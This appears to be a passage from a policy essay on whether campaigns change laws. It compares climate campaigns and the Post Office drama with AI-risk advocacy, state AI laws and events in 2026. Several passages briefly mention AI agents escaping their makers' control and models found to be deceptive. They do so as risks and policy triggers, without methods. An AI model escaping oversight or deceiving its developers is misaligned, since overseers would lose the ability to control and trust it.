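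*The Al Gore Effect* (Jacobsen, 2011) provides stronger evidence because it uses a comparison group and measures a behaviour that cost money. Jacobsen obtained the records of 12,902 carbon offsets, which are payments towards projects that reduce emissions, from Carbonfund, a nonprofit seller. He compared areas within ten miles of a cinema showing *An Inconvenient Truth* with areas further away. In the two months after the film's release, purchases in the nearby areas rose by about 50% relative to the others. The two groups had followed similar trends before the release and did so again after those two months, so the film is by far the most likely cause.

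By October, five months after the release, the effect had fallen to about zero. A year later, when the offsets expired, there was no sign that people had bought them again. Carbonfund did not remind buyers that a year had passed, and an email might have led some of them to renew.

The 50% also came from a tiny base. It amounted to 182 extra offsets at Carbonfund, or perhaps 7,280 across all sellers. The film took about $22.5 million at American cinemas between June and September, and the average ticket that year cost $6.55:

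22,500,000 ÷ 6.55 ≈ 3,400,000 tickets

3,400,000 ÷ 7,280 ≈ 470 tickets for each extra offset

Viewers may have done other things that Jacobsen couldn't measure. The closing credits suggested driving less and changing light bulbs, for example.

The Conversation's *Ten years on* cites Pew Research Center surveys in which the share of Americans blaming human activity for warming rose from 41% to 50% while the film was in cinemas. Only about 1% of Americans had bought a ticket, so viewers alone can't account for the rise, though publicity about the film might have contributed. By October 2009, Pew's figure had fallen to 36%. That year the House narrowly passed a bill to cap emissions, but the Senate never voted on it, and Congress passed no major climate law until 2022.

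The film-makers behind *The Age of Stupid*, a 2009 British climate film, wanted "to turn 250 million viewers into climate activists" (quoted in Howell, *Lights, camera... action*). Viewers came out more concerned, more motivated and more confident that they could make a difference, and some changed their habits. But the changes in attitude disappeared within 10 to 14 weeks. The audience was also unusually worried about the climate to begin with, a common problem with films that people choose to see.

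### The Big Ask

Gore's film may have mattered more in Britain. It was one of several events that pushed climate change up the political agenda in 2006, while the environmental group Friends of the Earth was campaigning for a climate law. The fullest account of this campaign, the Big Ask, is Carter and Childs's *Friends of the Earth as a Policy Entrepreneur*. Childs helped run the campaign and still worked for the organisation when he wrote about it, but the paper also draws on interviews with politicians and officials.

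The campaign started when Bryony Worthington, a campaigner at Friends of the Earth, noticed a flaw in government policy. Ministers had promised to reduce emissions by a certain percentage by 2010, but they could hit such a target after years of high emissions and then let emissions rise again. She wanted legal limits on total emissions over each five-year period. In early 2005 her colleague Martyn Williams wrote a two-page draft bill that required cuts every year. The bill didn't say how to make the cuts, and the campaign didn't even rule out nuclear power, so potential supporters had less to argue about.

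Local groups then collected postcards from constituents. About 200 seemed enough to get an MP to sign a parliamentary motion supporting the bill. By November 2006, some 130,000 people had contacted their MPs, or about 200 for each of the 646 seats, and 412 MPs had signed. ControlAI's tool has so far attracted about 30,000 people in Britain and the United States combined.

Signing a motion commits an MP to very little, and the government still saw no need for a law. Competition between the parties changed the government's position. David Cameron, who became Conservative leader in December 2005, was using the environment to soften his party's image. On 1 September 2006 he stood beside the director of Friends of the Earth and called for a climate bill, and the Liberal Democrats backed one the same day. David Miliband, the environment secretary, said privately that Labour could not be the only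 party against it. Within six weeks he had announced legislation.

The bill also grew stronger on its way through Parliament. Campaigners and MPs got the 2050 target raised from a 60% cut to an 80% cut, although the government refused to set binding annual targets. In October 2008 MPs passed the bill by 463 votes to 3. By then more than 200,000 people had written to or visited their MPs, according to Friends of the Earth Europe's *World's first climate law is a victory for people power* (2008).

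There is good evidence that the campaign shaped this law. The Climate Change Act is built on five-year carbon budgets, which were Worthington's idea, and the government hired her to help draft the Act. Miliband publicly credited Friends of the Earth. It's harder to say whether Britain would have passed some other climate law without the campaign, since scientific warnings, public concern and a major Treasury report on the economics of climate change also added to the pressure for one.

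Friends of the Earth took its Big Ask campaign to other European countries, including Hungary, where more than 400 civil society groups and a parliamentary committee supported a draft climate bill. The fossil-fuel industry opposed the bill, and the financial crisis had made climate change a lower priority. Despite the bill's broad support, the government had more to fear from passing it than from dropping it, and withdrew it just before the 2010 election, which the opposition won.

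### *Mr Bates vs The Post Office*

The quickest success is also British. Between 1999 and 2015, courts convicted more than 900 people who ran or worked in local post offices, mostly of theft, fraud or false accounting, because a faulty computer system called Horizon showed money missing from their branches. The broadcaster ITV showed a drama about the victims and their long fight for justice over four evenings from 1 January 2024. More than 9 million people watched the first episode.

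Within days, over a million people had signed a petition to strip the Post Office's former chief executive of an honour, and on 9 January she said she would give it back. The next day the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, promised a law to clear the victims. Parliament passed it in May, quashing hundreds of convictions in England, Wales and Northern Ireland, and Scotland soon passed its own law.

The timing strongly suggests that the drama deserves a large share of the credit. Journalists had been reporting on the scandal since 2009, but the courts had overturned fewer than 100 convictions before it aired. Still, the drama followed years of work by others. The High Court had ruled in 2019 that Horizon contained serious faults, the Court of Appeal had cleared 39 people in a single judgment in 2021, and a public inquiry was under way. In December 2023, weeks before the broadcast, the government's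 own advisers on compensation had urged it to overturn the remaining convictions.

The drama made the delay embarrassing in an election year, and ministers didn't need persuading that the victims were innocent. The victims were ordinary, identifiable people, and one short Act of Parliament could clear them. No party or industry wanted to defend the convictions. The main objection came from lawyers who disliked Parliament overruling the courts. Compensation was expensive, but the government already expected to pay it.

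### Which conditions hold for AI?

The table compares the campaigns on five conditions that seem to have mattered. The last column covers the international ban on superintelligence that ControlAI wants.

| Condition | Nuclear freeze | Gore's film, in the US | Big Ask | Post Office drama | Superintelligence ban |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A specific measure was ready | Yes, until Congress diluted it | No | Yes, a draft bill | Yes | Yes, for Britain |
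| One government could deliver it | No | Partly | Yes | Yes | No |
| Authorities agreed on the harm | On the harm, not the remedy | Scientists did, the parties didn't | Yes | Yes, after court rulings | No |
| Opposition was weak | No | No | Mostly | Yes | No |
| Parties competed to act | No | No | Yes | Yes | Not yet |

The nuclear freeze campaign is the closest match for AI. Both have had majority support in polls, a government that preferred to press ahead, and a remedy that depended on a rival power many voters distrusted. But the freeze campaign had an easier task in one respect. Trippenbach and colleagues point out that in 1983 everyone knew what had happened to Hiroshima and Nagasaki, and millions of people remembered the bombed cities of the Second World War. Extinction from AI has no past victims to portray in a drama, and a law passed after it happened would be no use. The nearest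 substitute is a smaller accident, such as an AI agent escaping its makers' control, but that also invites a more limited remedy.

Rules that one country can impose on its own companies are more like what the Big Ask demanded. For example, a requirement for independent safety testing has broad public support, and a single parliament could pass it. But the AI companies would be stronger opponents than those the Big Ask faced in Britain, where a group of energy companies joined the call for annual targets because they wanted certainty about future rules. Smaller demands can also leave most of the danger in place. Cutting the MX from 200 missiles to 50 was a real victory, but the United States still had thousands of nuclear warheads.

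Party competition is the condition most likely to change. Cameron took up the climate bill about nine months after becoming leader because it suited him. Friends of the Earth could not have counted on that when it wrote its draft, but the draft gave him something definite to support. ControlAI's bill could be useful in the same way if a British party leader decided to campaign on AI.

### The campaigns that nobody remembers

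These cases are a poor guide to how often such campaigns succeed, because people write about the famous ones. Suppose 100 campaigns try to change a law and five succeed. If researchers study four of the five successes and four of the 95 failures, half of the campaigns they study will have succeeded, when the true rate is 5%.

The same bias affects the conditions in the table. If dozens of forgotten campaigns also had a draft bill and a friendly party leader, those advantages don't explain why the Big Ask won. Friends of the Earth had used much the same methods in three earlier campaigns for laws on home energy and road traffic, and those campaigns achieved much less. The BBC drama *Cathy Come Home*, about a homeless family, caused a national outcry when about 12 million people in Britain watched it in 1966, but Parliament didn't give councils a legal duty to house homeless families until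 1977.

A fairer test would list all the campaigns before looking at their results. Britain's parliamentary motions would be a good place to start, because the number of MPs who signed each one is on record. The Big Ask's motion had 412 signatures, the fifth-highest total since 1939, and a researcher could check how many of the other leading motions ended in a law.

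## Have campaigns about AI risk changed laws or government decisions?

Campaigns have changed some laws, but modestly. Groups worried about extinction helped write and promote the state laws that make large AI companies publish safety plans and report serious incidents. In 2023 the British prime minister quoted the scientists' extinction statement days before he hosted an international summit on AI safety. But no government has paused AI development or banned superintelligence, and the alarm of September 2026 had not produced a law by early December.

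New AI capabilities and accidents explain government action at least as much as campaigns do. The US government took its toughest action against an AI company's models in June 2026, under a president who dismisses fears of human extinction from AI.

### The two letters of 2023

On 22 March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. The letter called on governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories refused. More than 30,000 people signed, including Yoshua Bengio and Elon Musk, who launched his own AI company that July. No leading laboratory announced such a pause and no government ordered one.

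The letter had more effect on people who were already writing rules. In April, twelve members of the European Parliament who were working on the EU's AI Act published a reply. They thought some of the letter's claims were alarmist, but agreed that very powerful AI needed political attention and called for a world summit. The Act, which became law in 2024, requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic risks" and report serious incidents. Its preamble lists problems of human control among those risks.

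The letter was probably only a small part of the reason for this policy outcome. EU governments had already included general-purpose AI in their draft of December 2022, and the Future of Life Institute had lobbied for this before ChatGPT came out. ChatGPT's release then gave members of the European Parliament a separate reason to worry about a gap in the law. The letter probably affected how much attention they gave to the most powerful models, rather than whether the Act covered those models.

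The Center for AI Safety's statement in May 2023 didn't ask for a particular policy, so nobody can say whether governments complied. US officials were already working on AI when it appeared. Vice President Kamala Harris had met the heads of four AI companies on 4 May, almost four weeks earlier. In July, seven companies made voluntary promises to the White House about testing, and in October President Biden signed an executive order that required developers of the most powerful models to report their training runs and safety tests to the government. The order was binding until President Trump revoked it on his first day in office in January 2025.

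Biden's deputy chief of staff, Bruce Reed, told the Associated Press that Biden had watched *Mission: Impossible – Dead Reckoning Part One*, in which the villain is a rogue AI, and came away with more to worry about. Reed also described briefings, fake images of Biden and voice cloning. The film is evidence that fiction can influence a president, but no campaign made it, and Biden's staff had been working on AI for months.

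Legislators who sign a statement on AI risk may still doubt the need for strict regulation. According to *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach*, Ted Lieu, a Democratic congressman from California, was the only serving legislator anywhere who had signed a statement on extinction from AI before ControlAI began its campaign. Yet in 2024, while co-chairing a House task force on AI, he was unconvinced that Congress needed to crack down on advanced models. Extracts from a POLITICO report, *In DC, a new wave of AI lobbyists gains the upper hand*, quote him as saying he would first "need to know what is the threat or the harm". His Republican co-chair, Jay Obernolte, said after months of conversations with IBM and its allies that more lawmakers were openly doubting the danger.

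### What moved British ministers?

Britain changed course quickly in 2023. In a policy paper published at the end of March, the government favoured light regulation through existing agencies and said little about extreme risks. By November it had hosted 28 countries and the EU for an AI safety summit at Bletchley Park and set up the AI Safety Institute, a government body that tests advanced models.

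| Date in 2023 | Event |
|---|---|
| 29 March | Ministers publish their policy paper on light regulation |
| 13 April | The investor Ian Hogarth warns of a race to "God-like AI" in the Financial Times |
| 24 April | The government announces £100 million for a taskforce on advanced models |
| 24 May | Rishi Sunak, the prime minister, meets the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic |
| 30 May | The Center for AI Safety publishes the extinction statement |
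| 7 June | Sunak announces a summit on AI safety |
| 18 June | The government appoints Hogarth to lead the taskforce |
| 1–2 November | The summit takes place and Sunak launches the institute |

The extinction statement came too late to explain the taskforce, which already had its money, or the first official mention of the danger. That was in Downing Street's account of the meeting on 24 May, which listed "existential threats" among the subjects Sunak and the executives discussed. But the statement was published eight days before Sunak announced the summit. On 31 May he said publicly that the government was looking very carefully at the warning, and in a speech on 26 October he quoted the statement in full.

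Sunak's words are good evidence that the statement gave him an argument, but weaker evidence that it changed his mind. A politician who has already decided to hold a summit will look for respected people to quote. Sunak also said in June that he wanted Britain to be the "geographical home" of global AI safety regulation. Private access to company executives, national ambition and the public warning all favoured a summit, and he didn't say which mattered most.

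Hogarth's appointment shows a shorter path from the press to government. Within ten weeks of publishing a long article about the danger, he was running the government taskforce responsible for addressing it. Its advisers included Bengio and Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher. Ministers may have chosen Hogarth for his experience as an investor, but they must have known about the article.

The governments that signed the summit's statement, the Bletchley Declaration, included the United States and China. They acknowledged a potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models and promised to cooperate, but none accepted a limit on what companies could build. In his October speech Sunak said Britain would not "rush to regulate", and that people need not lose sleep over extinction. The institute is the lasting policy outcome, because it has staff and a budget and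 survived a change of government in 2024. It relies on companies' cooperation to test their models and can't block a release. Labour promised binding rules for the most powerful models when it won the 2024 election, and in May 2026 ControlAI's supporters in Parliament were still asking it to keep the promise.

### California's veto

California's SB 1047 was the first serious attempt to turn fear of AI catastrophe into an American law. Scott Wiener, a state senator from San Francisco, introduced it in February 2024, and the Center for AI Safety's political arm was one of its official sponsors. The bill applied to models that cost more than $100 million to train. Their developers would have had to take reasonable care to prevent catastrophic harm, be able to shut a model down, and hire outside auditors.

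Supporters campaigned in public as well as in the legislature. More than 100 employees of AI companies signed a letter asking Governor Gavin Newsom to approve the bill, as did more than 100 people from the film industry, including Jane Fonda and Mark Hamill. Polls commissioned by supporters found that over 70% of voters favoured the bill's main ideas. A poll for the California Chamber of Commerce, which opposed the bill, found 28% in favour. As with other polls, these results may depend on how the questions were worded.

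Both houses passed the bill comfortably, but Newsom vetoed it on 29 September. He argued that a law based on a model's size and cost could give the public a false sense of security, because smaller models might be just as dangerous. He also objected that its rules did not depend on whether companies were using a model in risky settings. He had also said he feared a chilling effect on an industry centred in his state. OpenAI, Google, Meta, several venture capital firms and Nancy Pelosi, the former Speaker of the House of Representatives, had all opposed the bill.

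Legislators voted for the bill, and the polls gave Newsom no reason to fear that voters would punish him for signing it. This is hard to reconcile with Otto Barten's view that low public awareness doomed the bill. Newsom also had little reason to fear punishment for a veto, since hardly any Californians would choose a governor based on AI policy. Greater awareness might have helped if it had also made AI matter more to how people voted, but the companies' opposition was a more immediate problem.

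### How the states kept their power to legislate

In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have banned states from enforcing most of their own AI laws for ten years. The ban would have blocked Wiener's renewed attempt to regulate AI through state law in California. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban from the bill.

The margin makes the opposition look more united than it was. Ted Cruz, the ban's leading supporter in the Senate, had agreed on a five-year version with Marsha Blackburn, a Republican from Tennessee. She then withdrew, and Cruz voted with the majority. Blackburn wanted to protect children online and musicians in her state, which had a law against AI copies of performers' voices. Forty state attorneys general and 17 Republican governors had also objected, many because they disliked Congress taking power from the states.

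Groups worried about extinction lobbied against the ban, but they were a small part of a large coalition. One of their arguments seems to have reached people outside the coalition. Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Republican congresswoman who had voted for the budget bill without noticing the provision, said nobody knew what AI would be capable of in ten years, so tying the states' hands was dangerous. But she also said the ban violated states' rights, and she could have decided that AI was unpredictable without hearing any arguments about superintelligence.

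The vote prevented a policy change, a result that is easy to overlook. The states' victory was temporary. In December 2025, Trump signed an executive order telling the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court.

### The laws that passed

After vetoing SB 1047, Newsom asked a group of academics for advice, and in June 2025 they recommended that California begin with transparency. Wiener rewrote his next bill, SB 53, to follow that advice. Newsom signed it exactly a year after the veto.

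| Bill | Strongest requirement | Result |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 1047 | Take reasonable care to prevent catastrophe, with outside audits | Newsom vetoed it in September 2024 |
| California's SB 53 | Publish a safety framework and report critical incidents within 15 days | In force since January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act, as legislators passed it in June 2025 | Don't release a model that creates an unreasonable risk of critical harm | The governor demanded changes |
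| RAISE Act, as amended | Publish a safety framework and report critical incidents within 72 hours | Takes effect in January 2027 |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Hire independent auditors every year from 2028 | Signed in July 2026; takes effect in January 2027 |

California's two attempts at a law suggest that campaigners succeeded in 2025 mainly by asking for less. The bill's author and the governor were the same both times. By 2025 the public was a little more aware of the risk and the models were more capable, but the largest difference was in the bill itself. SB 53 dropped the general duty to prevent harm, the audits and the shutdown requirement, and Anthropic endorsed it before the governor signed.

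New York followed the same course. As Kathy Hochul, the governor, negotiated over the RAISE Act in December 2025, Transformer reported that she was trying to turn it into another SB 53, and a later headline accused her of having gutted it. The amended law has no ban on releasing dangerous models, and its maximum fine for a first violation fell from $10 million to $1 million. For a company with more than $500 million in yearly revenue, the smallest that the law fully covers, $1 million is at most:

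1,000,000 ÷ 500,000,000 = 0.2% of a year's revenue

The Illinois law is the exception to this retreat. It is the first state law to require yearly independent audits of large AI developers, according to *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), by the law firm Morrison Foerster.

These three laws are the best evidence that concern about catastrophe can become policy. SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill more than 50 people or cause $1 billion in damage, and lists a model escaping its developer's control as one possible cause. Someone worried only about deepfakes or jobs would not have written that definition. The campaign groups that sponsored the California bills clearly influenced the text, as did legislators such as Wiener and Alex Bores, who co-wrote the RAISE Act.

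Media work played a smaller part. The groups supplied legislators with drafts, experts and witnesses, which is closer to ControlAI's briefings than to a YouTube series. Publicity may have helped Wiener persuade colleagues that serious people were worried, and the 2023 statement gave him names to cite. None of these laws has been in force long enough to tell whether publishing safety plans makes a company less likely to lose control of a model.

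### September 2026

In September 2026 campaigners got the kind of publicity they had wanted for years. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Evan Hubinger responded to Jacob Coxon's resignation by calling him correct and admitting that Anthropic had no plan yet. Researchers had left AI companies with similar warnings before, but according to *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* (Nolan, 2026), it was new for important people still at the company to agree in public. Coxon also gave up his equity to leave, according to *Scoop* (Mills, 2026), so it is hard to accuse him of speaking for money.

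Their employers then took a similar position. On 12 September Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, argued in an essay called "We Must Pace the Frontier" for deliberately slowing the growth of AI's capabilities. SmarterArticles reports that Musk, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Sam Altman of OpenAI endorsed it, and that Altman said OpenAI would match the first of Anthropic's commitments. These statements created no legal duty, and the executives could change their minds.

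Some critics doubted the executives' motives. *Congressional Democrats in Hysterics About Saving the World From AI* (Wimbish and Dayen, 2026) suggests that finances, rather than safety, could be the real reason for a slowdown, since OpenAI and Anthropic were spending investors' money very quickly. A shared slowdown would let each company spend less without falling behind. This could help explain why chief executives agreed so readily, though it fits Coxon and Hubinger poorly. Wimbish and Dayen also ask why Congress should panic when it could use existing laws.

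Politicians from opposite ends of American politics have warned about AI. On 15 September, Bernie Sanders, a left-wing senator, and Steve Bannon, a former adviser to Trump, both appeared at a Washington conference on AI legislation. Curi (2026), in *AI alarm brings Bernie, Bannon together at D.C. summit*, presents their alliance as a sign of new pressure on the capital to act. Chris Van Hollen, a Democratic senator, called for mandatory safeguards and "a comprehensive testing regime", according to Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* (2026). Oliphant (2026), in *As Washington freaks out over AI, Trump declares full speed ahead*, thinks the average member of Congress probably had little idea what was going on as new models came out.

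President Trump was asked on 11 September whether he worried about extinction. He said he did not, and that his concern was America failing to win the AI race. According to SmarterArticles, he was soon calling the fears a hoax.

### A bill to ban superintelligence

On 23 September Sanders and Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman from Texas, unveiled *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, the bill that comes closest to what campaigners want. Their summary defines superintelligence as a system that matches or exceeds human abilities across a broad range of tasks, or that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity, for example by overthrowing the US government. The bill would ban anyone from developing or releasing such a system. It would also pause work on other advanced AI until a new federal department had written safety rules and begun reviewing models.

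Individuals who broke the ban could go to prison for up to 20 years, and companies would face the "corporate death penalty". The bill would also commit the United States to seeking agreements with other countries against superintelligence. Under the first half of the definition alone, a system that only matched people at most mental work would be illegal, although campaigners usually reserve the word "superintelligence" for one that far exceeds them.

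Dahlkamp and Brugger (2026), in *Bernie Sanders, Greg Casar call for ban on artificial superintelligence*, reported the plan for the bill on 3 September, five days before Coxon resigned, so it could not have been a result of his resignation. They linked the plan to a series of AI-powered cyberattacks. Sanders complained at the time of frightening new stories "nearly every day" about companies losing control of their technology, and he had already called for a halt to building data centres.

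Coxon and his colleagues may instead have affected how the bill was received. Several current employees of AI companies endorsed it, according to *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026). One of them, a software engineer at Google DeepMind speaking for himself, called an existential catastrophe the "most likely outcome" of the current path. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) placed the proposal in the context of calls from industry and government for a pause. *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* (Barrett, 2026) reported that on the day of the bill's launch, tech chief executives were urging the United Nations to act.

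ControlAI may have influenced the bill, though this is hard to establish. It has briefed more than 100 members of Congress and staff since mid-2025, and it told Pinsent Masons that it was working with legislators abroad on bans like the one it had drafted for Britain. The bill and ControlAI's British draft both define superintelligence partly by its power to overcome a government, make violations punishable by prison and require diplomacy towards a worldwide ban. But other groups, including MIRI, have published similar proposals, and any serious ban would need penalties and foreign cooperation. Drafts or emails from Sanders's office would show whether ControlAI influenced the bill.

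Cappelletti thought the bill was unlikely to pass a Republican Congress that had struggled to agree on much milder rules. By November it was also far more ambitious than its rivals. *On exporting agency to Washington, DC*, an essay by an AI safety researcher (ethanelasky, 2026), lists six other federal proposals, including the FRONTIER Act, the AI Incident Reporting Act and the AI Kill Switch Act. One of the six would override state laws without adding any safety rules that the researcher considers worthwhile. Congress had passed none of them.

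In September, then, there were many statements and much support for a bill that was already on its way, but no policy outcome followed in the next three months. That is a short time for a legislature in the middle of an election. Britain's Climate Change Act took two years from the government's promise to the final vote, even though all the main parties supported it. The test still counts against the stronger claim that a large enough shock to public opinion would force governments to act at once.

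### The midterms

Groups on both sides of the argument over AI regulation paid to influence the elections on 3 November, which gave Democrats large majorities in both houses. Leading the Future, whose donors include OpenAI's president and the venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, wants light national rules that override state laws, while Public First wants stronger safeguards. Both operate through super PACs, which can spend unlimited sums on elections as long as they don't coordinate with candidates.

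Leading the Future did badly. It spent $4.8 million on Darline Graham, a Republican Senate candidate, but she lost to a Democrat who called her "Data Center Darline" (Stan, 2026, *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*). Altman had already said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) describes industry groups changing tactics before the election because of a backlash in both parties.

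The groups that favoured regulation claimed a great victory. Two of them, Tomorrow Together and Guardrails Alliance, opposed a total of 11 candidates, all of whom lost. That total counts Jon Husted twice, because both groups opposed him in the Ohio Senate race. Gage (2026) also warns in *The AI Factions*, a guide to political spending on AI, that most of the candidates were Republicans, in a year when Republicans lost more than 40 House seats to Democrats.

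Public First supported candidates from both parties, so its results make it easier to separate the effect of AI as an issue from the effect of party. The table shows the general-election races that Gage names, except the safe seats where Leading the Future backed candidates.

| Group | Democrats it backed | Republicans it backed |
|---|---|---|
| Public First, for stronger safeguards | 4 of 4 won | 1 of 5 won |
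| Leading the Future, for lighter rules | 1 of 1 won | 0 of 3 won |

All five Democrats won and seven of the eight Republicans lost, whichever group had backed them. In Florida's 25th district, Jared Moskowitz, the Democrat backed by the industry group, beat the Republican backed by the safety group. Party clearly mattered much more than AI policy, though a small effect of AI policy could easily go unnoticed in so few races.

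Win rates can mislead even without a landslide. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) examines a claim by the cryptocurrency industry's main super PAC that it had backed winners in 86 of 93 races. Its candidates won all 74 races in which they were the favourites, and 10 of the 18 competitive ones. A group can buy an impressive record by giving money to candidates who are going to win anyway, and safety groups could do the same.

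AI-focused super PACs favouring regulation spent $44.4 million, compared with $27.9 million by those backing the industry, according to Gage. Much of the larger sum came from Anthropic, an AI company, rather than from members of the public worried about extinction. Anthropic gave Public First's nonprofit $20 million early in the campaign, according to Transformer's *Alex Bores wants to fix Dems’ AI problem*, and Gage puts the company's total at $40 million.

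Two of the legislators behind the state laws ran for Congress. Transformer's *The AI midterms have already begun* called Wiener and Bores "AI safety champions" when they announced their campaigns in 2025. Wiener won a seat in heavily Democratic San Francisco. Bores lost his primary in New York in June, after Public First spent about $15 million supporting him and the industry-backed Leading the Future spent about $8.1 million opposing him. The winner, Micah Lasher, also supports regulation and had campaigned on AI safety.

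Voters' own opinions about AI were mostly about data centres. In 40 of 41 local ballot measures, voters went against the industry. Chow (2026), in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, thinks opposition to data centres helped shape some key races. But Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in the Center for AI Safety's newsletter *AISN #85*, concede that AI's effect on the congressional results is unclear.

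The election result could change policy even if AI decided few votes. Hashim (2026), the editor of Transformer, predicts in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* that Congress will pass a bill in early 2027 with tough standards and compulsory testing and approval of the most powerful models. That bill would be stronger than the FRONTIER Act, which Obernolte wrote with Lori Trahan, a Democrat. Hashim bases this prediction partly on the view that members of Congress who saw the industry's spending fail should be less afraid that it will retaliate against them.

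The prediction depends on Trump. On the early count Hashim used, Democrats might hold 56 Senate seats and 261 in the House. They would need four Republican senators to reach the 60 votes that most bills require. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each house:

67 − 56 = 11 Republican senators

290 − 261 = 29 Republican representatives

Hashim thinks Trump might sign instead, because Trump hates losing and could blame the advisers who steered him against regulation. Nobody can check this prediction yet. A federal law could also leave the public with less protection if it replaced state laws with weaker rules, so Hashim pays attention to how far such a bill would override the states.

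### Britain's amendment and bill

ControlAI's supporters in Parliament have tried to change the law in two ways. On 18 March 2026 Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, and colleagues from three parties proposed an amendment (NC12) to a government bill on cyber security. Sobel had drafted it with ControlAI's help. It would let a minister order the shutdown of data centres or AI systems in an emergency, meaning a reasonable likelihood of large-scale damage to critical infrastructure, national security or human life.

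The minister would also have to write a report on what could cause such an emergency, including the development of superintelligent AI. ControlAI says the amendment describes these systems as able to "autonomously compromise national security, escape human oversight, and upend international stability".

Attaching the idea to a government bill was sensible, because ministers want the bill to pass and will find time for it. Someone could also support the power without believing that AI might cause extinction, since a minister might use it against a cyberattack. But it would apply only once an emergency was likely, and a British minister could not use it on a system that had already escaped to computers abroad.

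Only 11 MPs had signed NC12, and the House of Commons had not considered it by early May. *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach* nevertheless describes the amendment's appearance on the order paper as the first time Parliament had "considered" binding powers over catastrophic AI risk. NC12 was still only a proposal, and two debates in the House of Lords were a sign of interest, not a decision.

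Sobel's second attempt, the Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill, went much further. ControlAI wrote the bill, which would make it a crime to develop AI that could "neutralise, displace, circumvent, subvert, or render ineffective" the human authorities responsible for national security. It would also restrict earlier steps towards such systems and require the government to seek a worldwide ban. Sobel told MPs that superintelligence would be like a rogue power living inside the country's data centres. The bill is very unlikely to become law without government backing, and its chances fell further in September, when Downing Street refused to support a ban.

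### Do events matter more than campaigns?

A simpler explanation of this history is that governments respond to what AI does, and the campaigns happen to coincide with those responses. ChatGPT came out before the letters of 2023, and there were cyberattacks before the Sanders-Casar bill. Pinsent Masons notes that financial regulators around the world issued warnings about advanced AI in 2026 after companies and Britain's institute disclosed how capable and deceptive some models had become.

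American policy in June 2026 fits this explanation best. Trump issued an executive order that called for a voluntary framework giving the government access to the most advanced models up to 30 days before release, and explicitly ruled out licensing. Then on 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. OpenAI limited the release of another model at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026) argues that the result is a licensing system in practice.

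The government kept a leading company's best models off the market for almost three weeks, which campaigners had failed to achieve by other means. It did this three months before Coxon resigned, under a president who is not worried about extinction. The export controls it used are meant to keep sensitive technology away from foreign rivals, which suggests officials were thinking about who could use the models rather than whether anyone could control them.

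A comparison between countries also suggests that events, or at least the location of the companies, mattered more than campaigning. ControlAI's campaign was strongest in Britain, where ministers refused a ban and had still not delivered the rules they had promised. In the months before the American government acted, ControlAI had only about one person working full-time on Congress. But this is a weak test of campaigning, because the United States, unlike Britain, can control Anthropic and OpenAI directly.

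Campaigners reply that a government's response to an accident depends on what it already knows about AI risk. Officials who have never heard of loss of control may treat an AI agent's break-in as an ordinary crime, while trained staff may see an early sign of something worse. Britain's institute is the best support for this argument. The people who created it drew on the warnings of 2023, and three years later its tests were among the disclosures that alarmed financial regulators. The campaign had therefore helped produce a source of evidence that officials trusted, as well as a summit and a declaration.

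The state laws could work in the same way. Companies now have to tell Californian officials about critical incidents, including some they might have preferred to keep private, and those reports could prompt the next law. If so, campaigns and events can both contribute to the same policy and aren't competing explanations. The argument is hard to disprove, though, because a campaigner can claim to have helped bring about almost any decision. It would be more convincing if officials named a briefing or an article that had changed how they understood an incident. Sunak did something close to this in 2023, but no senior American official is on record as doing so for the measures of June 2026.

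Preparation also affects what a government does after a shock. *On exporting agency to Washington, DC* argues for having ambitious legislation ready before a serious accident, and compares it with the PATRIOT Act, which Congress passed within weeks of the attacks of 11 September 2001. Lawmakers in such a hurry use whatever text is available, including its mistakes. ethanelasky has heard that some current drafts would create government-licensed evaluators of AI systems but require them to be for-profit, which could exclude METR, one of the nonprofits with the most experience of testing advanced models.

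## Can raising the alarm make the risk worse?

Raising the alarm can make the risk worse, and some of the harm has already happened. Fear of AI helped bring about OpenAI, whose chatbot later set off the commercial race. Since 2023 liberals have become much more worried about extinction while conservatives have not, and technology investors have paid for a political campaign against AI laws. Two other dangers are still conjecture. A hurried AI law could fix bad rules in place, but none has yet, and the public could stop listening to warnings, but it hasn't after more than three years of them.

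### Drawing in rivals

Anyone who warns that AI could overpower humanity is also saying that AI could be extremely powerful. Richard Ngo, a former OpenAI researcher, uses "pessimization" for cases where people pursuing a goal bring about its opposite. Often nobody intends this. Campaigners develop ideas and tools for influencing something, and people with other aims pick them up. Ngo thinks this happens most easily when campaigners have no good proposals for what listeners should do. In his view, early warnings about AI alarmed people without giving them a useful task, and some of them founded AI laboratories.

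Warnings can make a risk worse, as a case from outside AI shows. In 1999 Ayman al-Zawahiri, who later led al-Qaeda, wrote in a memo that his side had noticed chemical and biological weapons only because its enemies kept saying how easy the weapons were to make. Al-Qaeda then started a weapons programme, though it achieved little.

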